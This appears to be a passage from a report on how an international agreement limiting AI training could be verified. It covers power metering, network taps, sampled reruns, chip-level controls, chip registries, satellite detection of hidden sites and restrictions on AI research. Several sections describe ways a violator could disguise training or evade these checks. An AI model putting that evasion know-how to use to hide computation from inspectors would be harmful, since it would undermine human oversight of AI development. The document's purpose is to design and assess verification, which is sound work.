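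Arms control offers a precedent. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. AI inspectors have a harder job in one respect, because a banned missile is a violation wherever it is found, while the same AI chip can do legal or illegal work and looks identical from the outside either way.

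### Measuring power

Power use during training often follows a regular cycle that inference lacks. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips work in step. They draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In inference, requests arrive at random and the mix of requests on each chip keeps changing, so power use rises and falls irregularly.

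Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this rhythm, and found that two readings a second were enough. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Since a day has 288 five-minute periods, a data centre doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably wait for a longer pattern before acting.

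They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held at full scale, 100,000 chips using the disguise would do only as much as 27,000 to 52,000 chips training openly. But all the power data came from a simulation, and the method would also flag other machinery with a similar rhythm.

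Researchers have also measured real chips, though usually one at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy by measuring the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against the hardest disguise they tried, but adding another test raised it to at least 98 per cent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own counters, which are easier to read than an external sensor. But the operator controls the machine that reports the readings and could falsify them, whereas inspectors can keep control of an external sensor.

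Inspectors could instead record a chip's electric current while it does its declared work, then flag any later departure from that recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 chip and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

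These results are impressive, but the monitor could miss hidden training when training had contaminated the recording. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor reacts. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million weights and did not test disguises that adapt to the detector. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

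Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. A simple way to write the relationship is:

energy = number of operations × energy per operation + overhead

Suppose the company declares 100 units of work, and the meter reading, minus overhead such as cooling and idle equipment, is 1,200 units of energy. If a unit of work can take anywhere from 8 to 12 units of energy, the declared work may account for all 1,200 or for only 800. If it accounts for only 800, the remaining 400 would be enough for 50 units of hidden work.

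*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the paper defines capacity by the number format of the declared work, and chips handle some other formats faster. With strict conditions, including reruns of the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. In the example data centre, that would still leave the capacity of 5,900 chips for hidden work, and at top speed those chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Inspectors can use a meter to help recognise training, but not to enforce a low limit on total computation.

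### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that process customers' requests. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes. A million tokens of text take about 2 megabytes, a million times less.

Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to make training impractical. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which would carry text easily but not training updates. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending 2 terabytes would take almost eight months. They think this setup would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

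Since then, researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that bandwidth caps on AI computing sites would probably not stop a determined and skilled developer. The same advances also weaken caps on each small group of chips, which are stricter than caps on a whole site. Slow links probably still make cheating more expensive, but inspectors can no longer treat them as proof that no training is taking place.

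### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors can also ask the company to account for what its chips did, then check a sample of its answers. Cankaya's design does this in five steps:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.
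2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The company keeps the data, along with a record of the work it belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching data to isolated computers inside its own building, and it fails the check if the data is missing or has a different hash.
4. The isolated computers repeat the declared work and compare the result with what the chips originally sent.
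5. Only a short verdict leaves the building. If something is wrong, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The hashes commit the company to its account before it knows which parts the inspectors will check. The design is also meant to work when neither side trusts the other's computers. At least three separate systems do the rerun, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and they release the verdict only if they agree. Simple optical parts split the signal on each cable so that both sides can see exactly what passes through. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar systems, which analyse radiation from a warhead but reveal only whether it passed.

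Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world, so it would not directly stop hidden training inside, but it would make it hard to get the trained model out. Nobody has yet built the complete system. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

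Random sampling keeps the amount of rerunning manageable. Suppose the company divides its records into a million units of work, of which 300 are forged, and the inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all units. Each forged unit has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 300 escape is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors find at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent. Other combinations give:

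| Forged units | Chance of finding at least one if inspectors rerun 1% | Chance if they rerun 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A large training run would require many more forgeries than this. If each unit is one hour of work by one H100 at 40 per cent of top speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 units. Inspectors who checked one unit in about 230,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one forgery. For the whole data centre, they would rerun fewer than 4,000 chip-hours a year.

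This calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a forgery. If it did so only half the time, the 95 per cent in the example would drop to 78 per cent. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single important forgery. In its experiments, *SciCheck* (2026), a system for spot-checking training, would catch somebody who tampered with one segment of a run, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

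A rerun can also give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of the sums affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips do huge numbers of such sums in parallel, so small differences accumulate. If inspectors tolerate these differences, a cheater may be able to hide something among them.

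For inference, this problem now looks solvable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs exactly when the records included the type of chip, the software, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. This failed for some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts how several Nvidia chips round numbers, so inspectors don't need identical hardware. The program is a proof of concept and would need to be faster for routine use.

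### Records that prove how a model was trained

If a company declares a small training run that the treaty allows, inspectors could check it by rerunning part of it. Scher and Thiergart trace this idea to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save fingerprints of the weights they hold, and developers keep a record of each training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match the fingerprints to declared runs. A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of undeclared training.

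The training record contains the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. An inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether it leads to the following checkpoint. This links a finished model to a particular amount of computation. Without this check, a company could train a large model and claim to have used much less computation than it did.

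Training is harder to reproduce than inference because a small rounding difference in one step affects all the steps after it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines normally produce different weights, so a mismatch in the final hashes doesn't prove that the procedures differed. One solution is to repeat only short stretches of the training, so that the differences have little time to grow.

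Another approach is to control the rounding. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, an auditor repeats the training run with rounding controlled, and both the developer and the auditor store fingerprints of the weights along the way. If the results differ, they compare fingerprints at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where the difference appeared, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the step where the runs diverge. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, which would be very expensive for a frontier model.

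*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the computation needed for checking by also recording the values that pass between blocks of a model's layers. A customer who pays for fine-tuning can then choose one block and a few steps to recompute. These methods are not ready for frontier training. SciCheck's models had at most 500,000 weights, roughly a millionth of the number in a large frontier model. SciCheck also did not yet check that the sampled segments formed one continuous run ending in the submitted model.

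Even perfect records cover only the work that the company recorded. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the verified work and check whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a violation. The example data centre has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99 per cent of the month's capacity to rule out a banned run. Over a year, leaving 1 per cent of capacity unaccounted for would allow more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A ban on runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check, because a single run would occupy all 100,000 chips for more than nine months.

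### Controls built into the chips

Chip makers could build some of these checks into the chips. These features, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms, could report or restrict what a chip does.

To produce a signed usage report, a chip records its work and signs the record with a secret key stored on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. A chip could prove its rough location in a similar way by answering a signal from a server whose position the inspectors know. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

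A chip with an expiring licence would stop working at full speed when the licence ran out, until it received a new signed permission. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would slow down as their licences expired, and nobody would have to seize them. The example data centre could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days and could reach 10²⁴ in seven hours. A licence that enforced the lower limit would therefore have to last only a few hours or allow a fixed number of operations.

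An embedded off-switch would let an authorised party stop a chip with a signed command. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes slowing the chip by restricting its access to memory. In the paper's simulations of an A100, cutting some memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. A limit on links would control which chips can exchange data with each other, so that small groups could do inference but not join a large training run.

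Some of the components already exist. Nvidia sells chips with Confidential Computing, a security feature that can restrict a chip to approved software and keep the data on it private. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They estimated in 2024 that a separate security processor, which could sit beside an existing chip and control its links, might take less than two years to design and test. Ma and colleagues note that most mechanisms for restricting chips are still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

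A hostile state could attack these mechanisms in several ways. If it extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false reports. It could also tamper with chips in the factory or on their way to the data centre. Researchers have shown that very small changes to a chip's materials can create a weakness that is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Chips already in use may lack these mechanisms, so governments might have to replace them.

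Cankaya therefore advises researchers to stop trying to build AI chips that two rival states would both trust, and to use several simpler devices that check one another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful. They think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but only with openly published designs, ways to compare a finished chip with its design, and extensive testing. For an agreement that has to start soon, Cankaya's approach seems safer because it works with the chips that companies already own.

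### Combining independent layers

Baker and colleagues don't expect inspectors to rely on any one method. They describe six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, and think that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. Their scheme applies to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects could continue unmonitored. The layers have different weaknesses, which makes them more useful together:

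| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness | What could compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The most direct view of what a chip does | Tampering by the manufacturer or the state | External sensors and taps |
| Network taps | Evidence of the data that chips exchange | Work that sends little or nothing past the tap | Power measurements |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | A check on declared work and total activity | Uncertainty about how much work the energy represents | Taps and signed usage reports |
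| Whistleblower programmes | Knowledge of plans and false records | Violations that involve only a few loyal people | Technical evidence |
| Interviews with staff | A chance to compare different people's accounts | Staff who lie convincingly | Records and reruns |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the operator's help | Findings that other countries can't easily check | Inspections on site |

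In the example data centre, a company that supplied false records for the reruns would also have to keep the power readings consistent with those records and keep the engineers who wrote the records silent to escape detection. If six independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be 1.6 per cent. If one weakness, such as a compromised supplier, made the three technical layers succeed or fail together, that chance would rise to 6.3 per cent. The inspectors should therefore avoid using the same suppliers and software for every layer.

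Governments could set up the people-based layers fairly quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work in a state that punishes disclosure. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 experiments have filled some of the gaps they listed, especially in recognising training from power use and in reproducing inference. Most tested one part of the system at a time, so there is still little evidence about how well the layers work together.

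### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to detect, because most of the computation can go to the model's attempts at tasks, which are inference. A data centre that only generated these attempts would not show the regular power cycle of pretraining or exchange large weight updates. A much smaller number of chips elsewhere, perhaps at an undeclared site, could update the weights. A test that only checks whether the declared chips are training would miss this.

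The inspectors would have to establish that the chips run the declared model, with its weights unchanged, and spend nearly all their time on it. A 2026 analysis concluded that checks on inference would substantially slow training with current methods only if they met at least one of three requirements:

- **Accounting for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory.** A state might be able to hide about 5 per cent of its chips anyway, so a smaller unexplained share at declared sites would add little.
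- **Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes.** Each wipe would erase any undeclared model, and the violator would have to load it again. At 100 kilobytes a second, loading even a small model of 3 gigabytes takes more than eight hours.
- **Leaving less than 0.01 per cent of the output traffic unexplained after reruns.** This would leave too little room to send out useful training data. Prototypes at the time left about 1 per cent unexplained, a hundred times too much.

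No demonstration had met any of these requirements. The analysis included a guess that a working check would delay developers for at least a year while they looked for new training methods, though AI systems might find them much faster. Its author later became more optimistic that researchers could develop some of the checks at short notice.

Cankaya's exact reruns remove the rounding differences that left so much unexplained in earlier prototypes. An inspector who can predict every digit of an output can also tell whether somebody has changed the weights. The method could satisfy the third requirement, but nobody appears to have shown that it works in a busy data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

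Memory wiping is still too slow. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates that wiping one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or about 43 minutes if inspectors removed the disks or sealed them off. Even 43 minutes is much longer than the few minutes required, and the chips can't serve customers during a wipe.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* takes another approach, using protocols that check for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training lacks. Roughly, anyone should be able to reproduce an inference output from a frozen copy of the model using only a small amount of input and computation. A large training run would exceed those limits by a factor of at least a million, because its result depends on an enormous amount of earlier computation. If the protocols prove reliable, inspectors could check whether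 a task's output depends on anything the company has not declared, rather than having to decide whether the task looks like training.

Even then, the treaty would have to say how to count permitted reinforcement learning. If producing the attempts took nine times as much computation as adjusting the weights, a limit that counted only the adjustments would allow ten times as much total computation as one that counted both.

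### Switching chips off when doubt remains

If inspectors cannot work out what some of the chips are doing, they can require the operator to turn those chips off, which is the fallback in MIRI's draft treaty. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing, because a disconnected chip draws no power and sends no data. Inspectors can unplug the cables, seal them and monitor the power meter.

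This fallback makes an agreement possible before the better methods are ready, but it can be expensive. If an hour on one H100 sells for $2, turning off the whole example data centre for a day costs the company almost $5 million in lost sales. The inspectors could usually start with the group of chips that caused the alarm. The company would have a strong reason to explain the problem quickly, but a government that wanted to harm a rival's industry might exaggerate it.

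The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to respond when a check finds a mismatch. Cankaya points out that the cause could be cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every one, a cheater could blame the equipment. Cankaya suggests testing the system to learn which errors are common, then agreeing on a series of steps that reveal more information until the cause is clear. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can switch chips off remotely.

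## Could training be hidden, or become too cheap to limit?

Inspections of declared data centres cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Enforcing a limit on training also requires keeping new chips out of secret sites and finding the secret sites that already exist. New chips are fairly easy to control because very few factories can make them. Finding small secret sites is much harder, and each year a violator needs a smaller site because researchers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation.

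### Tracking new chips from the factory

Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design AI chips but rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make nearly all of them. TSMC prints the circuits with ASML's machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

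Packaging and memory are good stages at which to count chips, because inspectors would have few other products to sort through. Four AI chip designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of each in 2025, measured by value, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which governments follow every AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and would halt production at any factory they could not track. The basic tool is a registry that gives each chip an identity number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium, and rates it as feasible in the near term. At any time, the records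 should balance:

chips made = chips installed + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed

If a factory has made 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 97,000 in data centres, 2,000 in transit and 500 destroyed, then 500 are missing.

A registry is useful only if its entries are accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors choose chips at random and trace their paperwork from the manufacturer to the final data centre. Tracing every chip would not be feasible, because chips often pass through server builders and resellers in several countries. But a small sample can reveal a large diversion, just as it can when inspectors rerun declared work. If 1 per cent of a country's chips have gone missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Because smugglers can forge paperwork, the auditors would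 also have to inspect the sampled chips at the data centre.

Inspectors could use timed signals to confirm a chip's rough location between visits. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an owner with physical access might extract the secret key that identifies the chip. They suggest identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead, which worked in up to 100 per cent of cases in small-scale tests.

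*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who uses it, that a tracking system would attract hackers, and that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers kept smuggling. The first objection matters less for a limit on training than for export controls. An export official has to know whether a chip in Singapore is used by an American company or a Chinese one, whereas a large unmonitored cluster would break the limit whoever used it. The objection about hackers applies to both.

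Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that US congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have location tracking or another way to monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since said that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its chips are.

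Without such tracking, smugglers have evaded American export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. The Chinese government had little reason to enforce the American rules. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare these chips, and its rivals would want proof that it had declared them all.

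China also has its own supply chain. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Inspectors at TSMC's factories would not see Huawei's chips, so tracking needs access to Chinese factories as well. A completely secret supply chain is much less likely. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a global halt, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the existing supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a secret factory would be more feasible if simpler chips were enough to violate the limits, but that it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

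### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on how large a hidden cluster could be.

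A million chips is about 5 per cent of the total. To reduce the number of hidden chips to 20,000, the most Krueger expects, governments would have to find 49 of every 50 now unaccounted for. Governments can compel owners to declare their chips and can search tax and customs records, which Epoch AI cannot do. Krueger's figure may therefore be achievable, but nobody has shown that it is.

Governments may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the chips to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a lot of computing power. Inspectors could still account for most of the world's AI computing power by starting with five American companies,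 which, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, own more than 70 per cent of it.

Governments may be the hardest chip owners to monitor. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a compliant state would need a way to prove that those data centres contained no undeclared chips.

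### How small a site can be found

Satellites can reveal a large data centre because its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually outside. The smaller the site, the more ordinary this equipment looks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual: only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, and this site needs about 2,000 |
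| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, and 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their main evidence is a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed the only four below that size, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

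Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research. But a good detection rate is only useful if there are few false alarms. If a program scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

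Electricity records could shorten that list. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so a steady load of 10 MW is a reason to look more closely, not proof. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though this was probably an undercount. Visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take about 25 inspections a week. There were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and visiting 30,000 in a year would take almost 600 inspections a week.

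Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Any such site would still need chips, electricity, cooling and staff, so a government that hid the building well might still be caught through its purchases or employees. *If Anyone Builds It* says with fair confidence that states could find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, which may not remain true.

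### The falling cost of a violation

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of top speed, does 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. It would need a little over three years to complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes a 100,000-chip cluster about four months. If intelligence agencies had a 30 per cent chance of finding the site in any one year, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding it before the run ended.

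But a violator might not need 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year for three years, the same capability would take 1/27 of the computation. The site would then need only about six weeks, and the agencies would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it in that time.

More recent estimates suggest even faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold, the run takes 28 hours. The next table shows how much depends on this rate:

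| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after three years | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 years 2 months | 32,000 |
| 1.6 times | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 months | 7,700 |
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 months | 4,000 |
| 3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 weeks | 1,200 |
| 10 times | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 28 hours | 32 |
| 50 times | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 13 minutes | 1 |

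After three years of tenfold gains, the run would take less compute than even MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Thirty-two chips, too few for satellites to detect, could finish it in a year.

The bottom rows are only rough estimates. Ho thinks the evidence is poor because developers rarely publish how much computation they used and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of capability. Estimates also differ in what they count. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its results range from 1 (no progress) to 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates only how quickly the computation needed to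 match an existing capability falls. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, but a violator would start by catching up.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements save more computation in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. As Ho recounts, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, the researchers estimated a gain of more than 20,000 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more computation. A cap on training would stop that growth in computation. The dependence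 on scale also matters for the table, because a violator who trains with a thousandth of the computation would miss some of the savings that appear only in large runs.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data, including data written by other AI models. In an early example, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. A hidden project could use existing models in the same way. Tenfold a year is therefore probably too high for a world with a strict limit, but even 1.6-fold a year would cut three years of hidden training to nine months.

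Better chips also help a violator because they let a site do more computation for training without using more power, and a site's power use affects whether satellites and electricity records can detect it. Nvidia's B200 chip, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. If future chips did three times as much computation per watt as the H100, a 10 MW site would have the computing power of 30,000 H100s. An agreement could prevent this by halting work on better AI chips, as MIRI proposes.

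Distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites connected by ordinary networks, would let a violator avoid having a large building. A hundred sites with 100 chips each would have the same computing power as one site with 10,000, and each could fit in a container. But communication between sites wastes some of the capacity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that the violator then needs more chips in total, which makes a chip registry especially effective. If half the capacity were wasted, the violator would have to hide 20,000 chips from the registry instead of 10,000. Distributed training is therefore a greater threat to satellite surveillance than to a well-kept registry. Barnett suggests further defences, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but warns that a competent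 violator might get around them.

### Restrictions on AI research

To stop better algorithms from weakening the limit, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research. Its lead author, Aaron Scher, has since examined how governments could check compliance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open which research to ban and lists 28 possible mechanisms:

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
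|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared organisations, such as AI companies | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, approval of research plans | Inspectors have to know that they are seeing all the work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, chips that run only approved models | Hidden chips escape these checks |
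| Spread of knowledge and capable models | 3 | Stronger security for algorithms, limits on building or sharing models that can do AI research | Algorithmic secrets are often small and easy to leak |

Research is harder to detect than large training runs because it can take so few chips. According to a 2025 analysis that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would allow clusters of up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so people could do a lot of forbidden research on unmonitored hardware.

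But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger runs, so researchers eventually have to test them with more chips. For this reason, Scher especially favours reviewing the code of training runs on declared chips. If a secret group tried to use a better method it had found in a large monitored data centre, inspectors could notice the unpublished technique. The group could still use it in a hidden data centre, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

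Researchers are also scarce. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, and most would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level if the research became a crime, but calls this speculative. As a simple illustration, suppose that progress slows in proportion to effort. With a tenth of the effort, a tenfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.26 times. After three years, the hidden site in the earlier example would need 19 months for its run instead of 28 hours. A ban could therefore be very valuable even if many people broke it.

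Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find the people who continue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

Restricting research would seriously limit scientific freedom. Some of Scher's mechanisms would require scientists to get approval before starting a project or publishing the results. US law offers a precedent, since it treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default. But AI research involves many more people, has far more peaceful uses, and often happens in public. Scher acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. Reviewers would therefore block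 some harmless work, and cautious scientists would avoid anything close to what is restricted. Those scientists could include alignment researchers, who also need to understand how models learn, so the restrictions might slow the work that a limit on training is supposed to make time for.

The monitoring could also be very intrusive. Scher's list includes software that records what employees do on their work devices, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors. Because violators would be rare, even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. If 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a lie detector that is right 90 per cent of the time would correctly flag 18 of them but also flag 1,998 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be guilty. Real lie detectors may be less accurate, since scientists have not established that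 they are reliable for screening. Scher concedes that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Supporters answer that waiting would lead to even more surveillance. If algorithms improve until a few chips are enough to train a dangerous system, governments that want to prevent it will have to monitor small businesses and perhaps private homes. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a version of this argument, warning that plans which start later will restrict personal freedom more. The argument is reasonable if restrictions on research work well. If they slow progress only a little, governments may end up monitoring research as well as small businesses and homes.

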